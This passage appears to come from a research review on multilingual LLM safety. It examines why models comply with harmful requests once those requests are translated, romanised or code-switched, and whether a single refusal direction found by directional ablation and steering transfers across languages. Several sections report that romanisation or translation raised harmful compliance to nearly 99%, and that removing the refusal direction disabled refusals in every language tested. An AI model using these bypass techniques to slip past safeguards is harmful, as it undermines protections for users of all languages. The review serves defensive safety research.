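Changing the script had the most striking effect in languages that the models otherwise handled fairly safely. Romanising the translation raised Llama's compliance in Hindi from 15% to 99% and Aya's compliance in Korean from 14% to 98%, so the language itself did not cause the increase.

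The results for languages already written in Latin letters are harder to interpret. Romanising Scottish Gaelic should change almost nothing, yet Qwen's compliance rate fell from 90% with plain translation to 0% after romanisation. Such a large difference between nearly identical texts suggests a problem in preparing or scoring the prompts, though Ifebi and colleagues take it as evidence that script determines the effect. They acknowledge that machine translation errors may have affected the transliteration results in particular.

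Some of the apparent compliance could also be confusion. Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as compliance, but their coherence check covered only language, characters and length, so an answer to the wrong question would pass. Mixed languages reduce performance on ordinary questions by about 11% on average, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, about 30% of one multilingual model's replies to harmful mixed-language prompts were confused.

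Ifebi and colleagues propose that romanisation destroys the representation of harm, that partial translation disrupts the model's identification of the language, and that plain translation often leaves a signal of harm too weak to trigger refusal. They measured the model's internal activity only on plain translations, so the first two explanations remain untested.

When requests were only translated, probes trained separately in each language gave an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the three better-resourced language groups. These include Swahili, in which Aya complied with 95% of harmful requests and Qwen with 96%. Models that recognised the harm but failed to decide to refuse would produce this pattern. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell towards chance in the later layers, so the models may not have recognised the harm. Ifebi and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational because they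 did not change the activations to test whether refusal returned.

Other results cast doubt on the explanation for romanised text. In Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment, the middle layers of a closely related Llama model still separated harmful from harmless prompts in romanised Hindi-English, if the probe was detecting harm. *Script Gap* found a similar pattern in a task other than refusal, sorting medical messages by urgency. The models' written reasoning captured the symptoms in romanised messages, but they performed 8.6% worse on average than in the native script. Applying the Minionese probes to its own romanised prompts would show more directly whether the signal of harm disappears or the model fails to act on it.

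## Does a refusal direction found in one language work in another?

If a model refuses in English but not in Yoruba, it may have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, or a single mechanism that Yoruba requests fail to trigger. Directional ablation can help distinguish these cases. Suppose a researcher computes a refusal direction only from English requests and removes it while the model processes Thai requests. If the model stops refusing them, refusals in the two languages share at least part of a mechanism.

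A drop in refusals is not enough evidence, because removing a direction can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues checked for this in English with Llama 3.1 8B. Removing their chosen direction lowered the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and left accuracy on a set of science questions at about 52%. Removing another difference-in-means direction, taken from layer 3, lowered the refusal rate to 55% but reduced accuracy to 33%.

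### Removing a direction in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by translating English requests into 13 other languages with Google Translate. When they translated the harmful test requests back into English, the Yoruba versions resembled the originals least, scoring 72 out of 100 for similarity, while the ten other languages they checked scored between 82 and 91.

For each language, they computed candidate directions in the same way as Arditi and colleagues. They kept the one whose removal most reduced a refusal score, provided that it changed the probabilities of the first token only slightly. If $P_R$ is the probability that the reply begins with one of the model's usual refusal tokens in that language, the score is

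$$\text{refusal score} = \log P_R - \log(1-P_R)$$

They then tested the directions on 572 other harmful requests per language. An automatic judge read English translations of the replies. Without intervention, the compliance rate in Yoruba was 56.6% for Gemma 2 9B, 74.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 82.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the other languages it was never above 30%.

Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in every language and in all the models from four families. Even in Yoruba, where there were fewer refusals to remove, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 57% to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance rates close to or above 90% in all the better protected languages. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well, but the Yoruba direction transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen. It transferred better in Gemma,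 which refuses more often in Yoruba than Llama or Qwen does.

Wang and colleagues presented this at NeurIPS 2025 as evidence that directions from any "safety-aligned" language transfer to the others. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They use the term loosely, counting Korean as safety-aligned although Llama complied with 29% of harmful requests in Korean.

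*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a very different kind of model, one that fills in masked words over several passes. Refusal directions transferred both ways between English and Chinese in that model, although the English direction had no effect on Llama 3 8B.

### Adding a direction

Wang and colleagues also added directions from English, German and Thai. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance rate fell to 0% in most languages and to 28% in Yoruba. But they tested only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. Gemma may well have refused harmless requests too, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that adding a refusal direction makes models do this.

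Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, included a benign arm. He computed a direction from harmful and harmless English prompts, and whenever an activation's projection on it was below a set level, he raised it to that level. In Llama 3 8B, this made the model refuse 96% to 100% of harmless requests. Qwen2.5 7B had more varied results at the highest setting:

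| Language | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, after | Harm gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 12 |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 5 |

In Hausa, the model hardly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, although the results on harmful requests alone look about as successful as those in Igala. Even the larger gaps may overstate the recovery, because Faruna found that most apparent refusals from models of this size expressed uncertainty about the language instead of objecting to the request.

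The study is small, with 50 harmless prompts, and some of its figures conflict. It reports that adding the English direction reduced refusals in Arabic on every model, but one of its tables shows Llama 3 8B's refusal rate rising by 21 points. It gives Qwen's refusal rate in Arabic as 11% before any change, while Wang and colleagues' results for the same model imply about 84%. Different prompts could hardly explain a gap that large, so the Arabic result may be due to a problem with how refusals were counted.

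### The explanation from poor separation

If the direction is shared, why does refusal fail in some languages? Wang and colleagues first compared the directions themselves and found them approximately parallel, with the highest cosine similarities near the layers from which they had taken the directions. They then looked at how well harmful and harmless requests separate at those layers. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance from the other requests of its own kind and $b$ its average distance from those of the other kind. The silhouette score is the average of

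$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the two clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models. Wang and colleagues concluded that harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated in other languages, and that this weakens the refusal signal and lets some harmful requests through.

The scores do not fit this explanation well once one compares the other languages with each other:

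| Language | Llama: compliance | Llama: separation | Qwen: compliance | Qwen: separation | Gemma: compliance | Gemma: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.25 | 23.4% | 0.22 | 7.9% | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

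In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has a higher separation (silhouette) score than German, although the models comply far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. If they are right, the score is a poor measure of the property their explanation depends on.

A different experiment supports them better. They calculated the difference between the average activations of harmful requests the model had answered and those it had refused. Shifting the answered requests along this difference, toward the refused ones, reduced compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25% in six languages. Where a request lies in activation space therefore affects whether the model refuses it. The six languages did not include Yoruba. The experiment also did not test harmless requests,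 so it is unclear whether the models had become more sensitive to harm or just more inclined to refuse.

### What the filter does to poorly protected languages

Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues dropped every harmful request with a negative refusal score. The score is negative when $P_R$ is below one half, so the filter keeps the requests that the model would probably refuse. Without this filter, the calculation in Yoruba would mostly compare harmful requests that the model answers with harmless ones that it also answers, and the difference might have little to do with refusal.

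The filter removes very little in English, but it removes most of the harmful requests in a poorly protected language. Those that remain may be unusual, such as the bluntest ones or ones in which the translator left some English. The model may not even have refused some of them. Llama's usual refusal token for Yoruba is the English word "I", which could also begin "I don't understand". A direction based on such requests would partly distinguish confusing text from clear text.

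When a direction from Yoruba transfers poorly, refusal in Yoruba may work differently, or the filtered requests may give a bad estimate of a shared direction. The filter could also make languages look more alike than they are, by selecting the requests that the model treats most like their English versions. A useful control would be to compute a direction from the English versions of the requests that pass the filter in Yoruba. If that direction transferred well, the selection of requests could not be the main reason the Yoruba direction transfers poorly.

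### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so Anastasiia Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is close to Persian. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, rather than native knowledge of the three added languages, and was least confident about the Bashkir translations.

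The table gives compliance rates after removing a direction from each language, with a corrected effect in brackets that the next part explains.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
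| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.26) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as the English one on English and Belarusian requests, although Qwen already complied with a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian. A direction can therefore transfer from a language in which the model does not refuse every harmful request. The Bashkir direction, however, had almost no effect on English requests.

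### Correcting for a high starting point

Qwen refused harmful requests in Bashkir more often after Ivanova removed Bashkir's own refusal direction. Its compliance rate fell from 87.9% to 72.2%. In English, where the rate starts at 4.9%, a rate of 72.2% after removal would mean that the removal had disabled most refusals.

To make languages with different starting points comparable, Ivanova divided the change in the compliance rate $c$ by the largest increase that was possible:

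$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

For Bashkir's own direction, this gives

$$\Delta = \frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{-0.157}{0.121} \approx -1.30$$

A value of 1 means the removal eliminated all the remaining refusals, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative value means refusals increased. A small raw change can also be a large corrected effect. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik by only 7 points, but only 8 points were available, so the corrected effect is 0.89.

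Negative values are easy to misread because the formula divides a fall in compliance by the largest possible rise. The lowest possible value is $-c_{\text{before}}/(1-c_{\text{before}})$, which is about −7.3 for Bashkir but only −0.05 for English. Dividing a fall by the starting rate is clearer. By that measure, removing the Bashkir direction eliminated about 18% of the model's compliance in Bashkir. The rates alone do not show why compliance fell. The model may have started producing broken replies that the judge counted as refusals, or the direction may have carried something that helped the model answer.

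The correction also magnifies noise when few refusals remain. If the Bashkir figures come from the usual 572 requests, Qwen had refused only about 69 of them. The effect of 0.13 for the Belarusian direction is then a net change of nine requests, and the 95% interval for the compliance rate (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the starting rate.

The Tajik direction clearly affects refusal, though much less than the English one does. Removing it raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, and both intervals are far above the starting rates. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any of the four languages, but this is too strong for Tajik.

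Removing the Tajik direction had no net effect on refusals in Tajik, while removing the English direction eliminated most of them. In Bashkir, removing the English direction also eliminated most refusals, but removing the Bashkir direction increased them. These results fit better with a shared refusal mechanism than with separate ones, because if each language had its own mechanism, its own direction should work best. The shared mechanism would then be hard to locate from Bashkir or Tajik requests, perhaps because so few of them lead to a refusal. Ivanova tested only one model and does not report how many training requests passed the filter.

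### When geometry and behaviour disagree

In Ivanova's results, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, the separation scores largely follow the compliance rates. The scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. At layer 30, the layer the English direction came from, only the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one. The Tajik and Bashkir directions were almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01 for Bashkir.

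This is consistent with the Bashkir direction having no effect on refusals in English. But the Tajik direction did affect refusals in English and Belarusian, so low similarity at one layer does not rule out transfer. This may be partly because directional ablation acts at every layer, while this comparison looks at only one. When Ivanova compared the directions across layers, the Bashkir direction aligned best with the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at layers 20 to 25. The separation scores also come from layer 30, so they may underestimate how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests in these two languages.

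Parallel directions can also differ greatly in length. Oppong and colleagues' measure, described earlier, shows how much of the English direction another language reproduces. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two differences in means, it equals

$$\text{retained} = 100 \times \cos\theta \times \frac{\lVert r_{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}$$

A language's refusal direction could be identical to the English one and the language could still retain only 10% of the English separation between harmful and harmless requests. The low figures that Oppong and colleagues found are therefore compatible with nearly parallel directions, and cosine similarity alone would not measure the weaker separation.

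Similar harm directions across languages do not guarantee similar refusals. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harm directions in English and several Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, but they were almost unrelated to the change in activations that accompanies refusal.

### What successful transfer proves

Removing a direction tests only the refusals that already occur. If a model refuses whenever the projection $\hat r^{\top}x$ exceeds a threshold, removal sets the projection to zero and the model stops refusing, whatever the language of the request. The model answers requests whose projection was already below the threshold both before and after removal. In Tajik, the model answered 92% of the requests before removal, and removing the English direction eliminated nearly all of the few refusals. This shows that those refusals depended on the direction, but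 it does not explain why the model answered the other requests.

Finding that out requires measuring how strongly harmful requests activate the direction in each language. Ifebi and colleagues did this with the Minionese requests. They started with a direction that separates refused from answered English requests, then adjusted it to increase the difference in projection between harmful and harmless requests in English and in the other languages.

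| Model | Difference in English | Average difference in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

The refusal direction carries over to other languages, but harmful requests activate it less there than in English, especially in Llama. In the lowest-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, the difference in projection between harmful and harmless requests was close to zero in all three models, even though the adjustment had rewarded differences outside English. Four other directions fitted for each model barely separated harmful from harmless requests outside English, and some gave harmless requests the higher projection.

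The near-zero differences in projection are not enough to show that Ifebi and colleagues are right to conclude that the model's representation of harm has collapsed in these languages, because information about harm may lie along other directions. Probes could still detect harm in Swahili, which also had differences near zero, and Aziz and colleagues argue that harm generally stays readable in low-resource languages.

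## Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

Aziz and colleagues tested whether a model misses the harm in low-resource languages or recognises it but fails to act on it. They computed a harmfulness direction from languages in which the model refuses reliably, then checked whether it also separates harmful from harmless requests in languages in which the model often doesn't refuse. If the two kinds of request overlap along that direction, the model may have no usable signal of harm. If the direction separates them and the model still answers the harmful ones, it probably recognises the harm but doesn't act on it.

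They also removed and added the direction to check that refusal depended on it.

### Refusal and readability in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and the seven medium-resource languages each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, with less than 0.1% each, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. For each language, the table shows how many of the 572 harmful test requests each of three models refused.

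| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

In the low-resource languages, the models refused only about 10% of harmless requests, so the gap between their refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was about 34 percentage points, compared with 87 in the high-resource languages.

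To measure the model's recognition of harm, the researchers took its activations at the last token of each prompt, pooled them over the ten high-resource languages, and subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. A request's harmfulness score is the projection of its activation onto the resulting direction.

For each model, they used the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most. In high-resource languages, removing it brought refusals of harmful requests close to zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Refusal therefore depends on the direction they use to measure harm.

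The score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and well above chance even in the worst cases. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and the low-resource languages needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate.

The paper's title calls these failures "action failures, not representation failures". The paper concludes more cautiously that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures in these models and languages, and that the scores can weaken as well as shift.

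Some of the missing refusals may be due to the models' confusion. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, so the 43.9% doesn't show how often the models gave harmful help. Confusion is plausible in models of this size. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports a test in which four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters had to summarise the goals of harmful requests. They recovered 99.2% of the goals in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. People who checked 600 replies in low-resource languages for Aziz and colleagues counted 127 refusals, while the judge counted 146.

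### How harm can stay readable while refusal fails

A high AUROC and a low refusal rate are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses any request with a score above 6, and five harmful and five harmless requests have these invented scores:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
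| Second language | 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5, 6.5 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. But the model refuses only one harmful request in the second language, because the other four score below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 2.5 or adding 3.5 to every score in the second language would fix this without teaching the model anything new about harm. Adding 7 would make the model refuse all the harmless requests as well.

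A researcher could also find a good threshold from very few examples. With one harmful request at 4.5 and one harmless request at 1, the midpoint is 2.75, which separates the two groups. An unlucky pair at 6.5 and 2 would put the threshold at 4.25 and miss two harmful requests. But if the groups overlapped heavily, no threshold would separate them well, and the model would need a better signal.

### The repair as a test of the diagnosis

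If the scores have merely shifted, a few examples in each language should be enough to reset the threshold. Aziz and colleagues first tried this by using the score to classify requests, without changing the models' behaviour. Thresholds set on high-resource languages were often badly placed, especially for Qwen and Llama, but one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language usually improved them considerably. With so few examples, the high-resource direction generally classified requests better than a direction computed from the low-resource language.

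They then used a classifier to control refusal. It combined ten directions from the high-resource languages. When it labelled a request harmful, the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, and when it labelled a request harmless, they removed the direction. These are the resulting harm gaps in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Model | No steering | Classifier from high-resource languages | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language |
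|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The new method's average harm gap was 54.5. Two earlier methods that adjust steering to each request, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. CAST left the gap about where it was without steering, and AdaSteer made the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests. The new method raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless ones only from 9.9% to 12.7%, and it barely changed scores on a multilingual knowledge test.

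These results support the diagnosis, but the threshold seems to have mattered less in some models than in others. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came before any low-resource examples were added to the classifier's data. Llama was the only model where steering did worse than no steering without those examples and much better with them. The 32 examples of each kind were also used to train the classifier, so they did more than move its threshold.

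The method also replaces the model's decision with a separate classifier's. The method's success shows that the activations contain enough information to identify many of the requests the model should refuse, and that adding the direction can make the model refuse them. It doesn't show that the model itself compares a single score with a fixed threshold.

### Requests that stayed unrefused

After steering, the models still answered about a third of the harmful low-resource requests. Aziz and colleagues divided these failures by what the classifier had done:

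| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier detected harm, but steering did not produce refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier or threshold could prevent most of the remaining failures in Gemma, but not in Qwen. The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful requests as harmful. For 52.1% of all harmful requests, the researchers added the direction and the model still did not refuse.

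The addition may have been too small, since Aziz and colleagues used the same strength for every language and had found that low-resource languages needed a stronger one. Qwen may also have been unable to write a clear refusal in Amharic. Native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found severe script corruption in its Amharic replies, and the judge would usually have counted a corrupted reply as a non-refusal.

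Steering also worked less well on requests about local sensitivities. Aziz and colleagues tested it on IndoSafety, a set of requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Steering raised the refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of the harmful requests. But among those about region-specific sensitivities, the classifier detected and the model still didn't refuse 39.4% in Qwen, 49.8% in Llama and 8.2% in Gemma. The test covered only harmful requests, so the harm gap is unknown.

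### Whether the score measures harm

The case that the model still recognises harm rests mostly on the AUROC, and a high AUROC is easier to reach when harmful and harmless requests also differ in other ways. PolyRefuse takes its harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. A model could tell many of these apart by topic or phrasing, perhaps even in a language it barely understands.

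Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with two sets of requests. One paired AdvBench with Alpaca. The other came from XSTest, a collection in which the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. They trained a separate probe on the English version of each set and applied it to nine other languages. These are some of the AUROC values for Qwen2.5 7B:

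| Language | AdvBench and Alpaca | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe trained on XSTest was still somewhat informative in Telugu and Swahili, but it was close to chance in Amharic. Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. There, the probe for the easier set worked best at layer 3 and the XSTest probe at layer 20. This fits the idea that the easier set can be separated by simple features of the text, without much understanding.

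Poor translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda back-translated the requests and found nearly equal similarity to the originals in Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, although the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But similarity scores can miss the errors that matter most here. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one often depends on a double meaning, such as "killing" a computer process, and a translator may choose a word that has only the violent meaning. The paper also describes both groups of XSTest requests as safe, which would mean the experiment did not measure harm. This is probably a slip, because the group sizes match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

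A failed transfer is also limited evidence that the model represents harm less well. The probe learned from 450 English requests, and a probe trained in Amharic might find information that the English one misses. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their results are at least good evidence that Aziz and colleagues' AUROC values overstate how well the models distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

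This weakness exists in English too. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) computed difference-in-means directions for five models from AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs of English requests about the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. Thresholds carried over from the broad data caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for Llama). Directions of this kind seem to detect risky topics better than harmful aims, so some of the signal that survives translation may reflect the topic.

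Oppong and colleagues' results conflict more directly with those of Aziz and colleagues. In Qwen2.5 7B, Oppong and colleagues' literal prompts retained −1.1% of the English difference between unsafe and safe prompts in Swahili and −1.2% in Amharic. If a language retains none of that difference, its unsafe and safe prompts have the same average score along the English direction, so the AUROC would normally be close to 0.5. The two findings can't both hold for the same requests, layer and direction.

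The choice of prompts is a likely reason for the conflict. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless requests into every language, while Oppong and colleagues drew their safe prompts from different datasets for different languages. Using the same requests makes Aziz and colleagues' comparison between languages more reliable, though it doesn't make their harmless requests any harder to recognise.

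### Clustering, readability and use

Wang and colleagues attributed weak refusal outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. They relied partly on silhouette scores, which can be low even when one direction separates the two groups perfectly. The scores use distances across all the dimensions of the activations, and most of those dimensions have nothing to do with harm.

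For example, suppose that any two requests of the same kind lie 10 units apart because of their topics and wording, and that harmful requests differ from harmless ones by a further 2 units in an unrelated direction. The average distance to requests of the other kind is then $\sqrt{10^2+2^2} \approx 10.2$, and the silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{10.2-10}{10.2} \approx 0.02$$

A linear probe could separate the groups without error, even though a score this low normally suggests that they overlap. The poor clustering that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with Aziz and colleagues' high AUROC. AUROC is the more relevant measure for a decision made along one direction, provided that the requests differ mainly in harm.

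Even when a probe detects harm perfectly, the model may not be able to act on it. Weng and colleagues could identify harmful requests from the internal states of models that had not been through safety training. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar case in Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model that rarely refuses. A probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00, but amplifying the refusal direction never made the model refuse. Small changes had no effect, and larger ones broke its output.

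Recognition and refusal can also depend on nearly unrelated directions within one model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The paper also finds that refusal depends on harm in some models and on broader moral content in another. A probe could therefore detect harm successfully while measuring something that barely affects whether the model refuses.

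Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence than a classifier alone could give, because adding their direction restored refusals in low-resource languages. Their models, unlike Codestral-Mamba, therefore have a mechanism for refusing in those languages. But adding a direction can also make models refuse harmless requests, so restored refusals don't prove that a model had recognised harm. The evidence for recognition still comes from the classifier's ability to pick out harmful requests, and its strength depends on how hard those requests were to tell apart from harmless ones.

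### Anchoring refusal in African languages

Other attempts to restore refusal support the idea that the mechanism is shared. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova added the English refusal direction in Qwen2.5 14B, and compliance with harmful requests fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The proportionally smaller drops in Bashkir and Tajik would be expected if harmful requests in those languages start from lower scores, but they could also mean that the direction suits those languages less well.

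Faruna calls the method described earlier refusal anchoring. With $\hat v$ as the English direction and $\alpha$ as the minimum projection, the change to an activation $x$ is

$$x' = x + \max(0,\ \alpha - \hat v^{\top}x)\,\hat v$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, this increased refusals of harmful requests by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. Faruna checked a sample of the replies and judged 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala to be genuine, much higher shares than in the smaller models. He did not measure how often the 70B model refused harmless requests. Among the models for which he did, Mistral 7B had the best balance. Its refusals of harmful requests in Igala rose by 75 points, and it refused 6% of harmless requests.

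Unlike Aziz and colleagues' method, anchoring doesn't first decide which requests are harmful. In the invented example, raising every score in the second language to at least 7 would make the model refuse all ten requests. The same thing may have happened in Llama 3 8B, which refused nearly all harmless requests after anchoring.

The formula also gives every request below $\alpha$ the same score, yet Qwen2.5 7B kept a harm gap of 45 points in Igala. Either some harmful requests scored above $\alpha$, or the model's refusals also depended on information outside that direction. If the second explanation is right, a shifted threshold on one score doesn't fully explain how Qwen refuses.

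Faruna attributes the original failures to distance from English, which he measures by comparing the average activations for harmful requests in each language with those in English. For Llama 3 8B, this distance was 0.95 in Yoruba and 0.90 in Arabic, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Yet the model refused 14% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 90% in Arabic, so languages at similar distances can have very different refusal rates. This is probably because the average activation also reflects the language itself. Isolating the part that reflects harm requires subtracting the average for harmless requests in the same language, as Aziz and colleagues do when they compare scores within each language.

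## Tracing the failure to layers, attention heads and experts

If a model internally represents a Hindi request as harmful but answers it anyway, the failure occurs between recognition and reply. Comparing that run with one in which the model refuses the same request in English can help locate the failure. Researchers can copy activations from parts of the English run into the Hindi run and see which ones restore the refusal. They can also estimate how much each part of the model contributes to a refusal, then test the estimate by changing that part.

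### Copying states from the English run

Researchers call this copying activation patching. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the usual three runs, which for refusal would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the English request, which it refuses, and save the residual stream at every layer.
2. Run it on the translated request, which it answers.
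3. Run the translated request again, but at one layer and token position replace the vector with the saved English one. Then let the model finish.

They repeat the third run for each layer. If $m$ is a refusal score, such as the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal, a patch at layer $l$ closes this share of the gap:

$$R_l = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{translated}}}{m_{\text{English}} - m_{\text{translated}}}$$

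An $R_l$ of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it returned the score to its English level. If $R_l$ starts to rise at a given layer, the English run has built up something by that layer that the translated run lacks. A high value at the last layer is uninformative, because the model then predicts the next token from the English vector alone.

The two runs rarely line up token by token, because a translated request may have three times as many tokens as the original and a different word order. Researchers therefore patch at tokens that both prompts share, usually the last few before the reply.

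Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, patched activations on multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in another language. For 148 such questions in Italian, they copied the vector at the second-to-last token from the English run into the Italian run. Patches in the early layers rarely helped. A patch at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers, and patches after layer 25 did little, presumably because the wrong answer had already reached the last token.

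To test whether the English vector carried only the letter of the correct option, the researchers also copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. At layer 14, 41.2% of the Italian answers changed only when the vector came from the matching question, so a large part of the effect came from the question's content.

A patch can also change the language of the reply. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) patched a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model during translation. At layers 15 and 16, the patch switched the output to English equally well whether the vector came from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average of many. The vector from the same sentence did better only from layer 17 onward. In a reading test, matching vectors raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other passages left it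 at about 26%, close to chance.

For refusal, the most useful control is a vector from a harmless English request. If this vector also restores refusal, the patch may only be switching the model to English, in which it refuses more readily. A vector from a different harmful request would probably work as well as the matching one, but this would not count against the result, since a decision to refuse need not depend on the topic.

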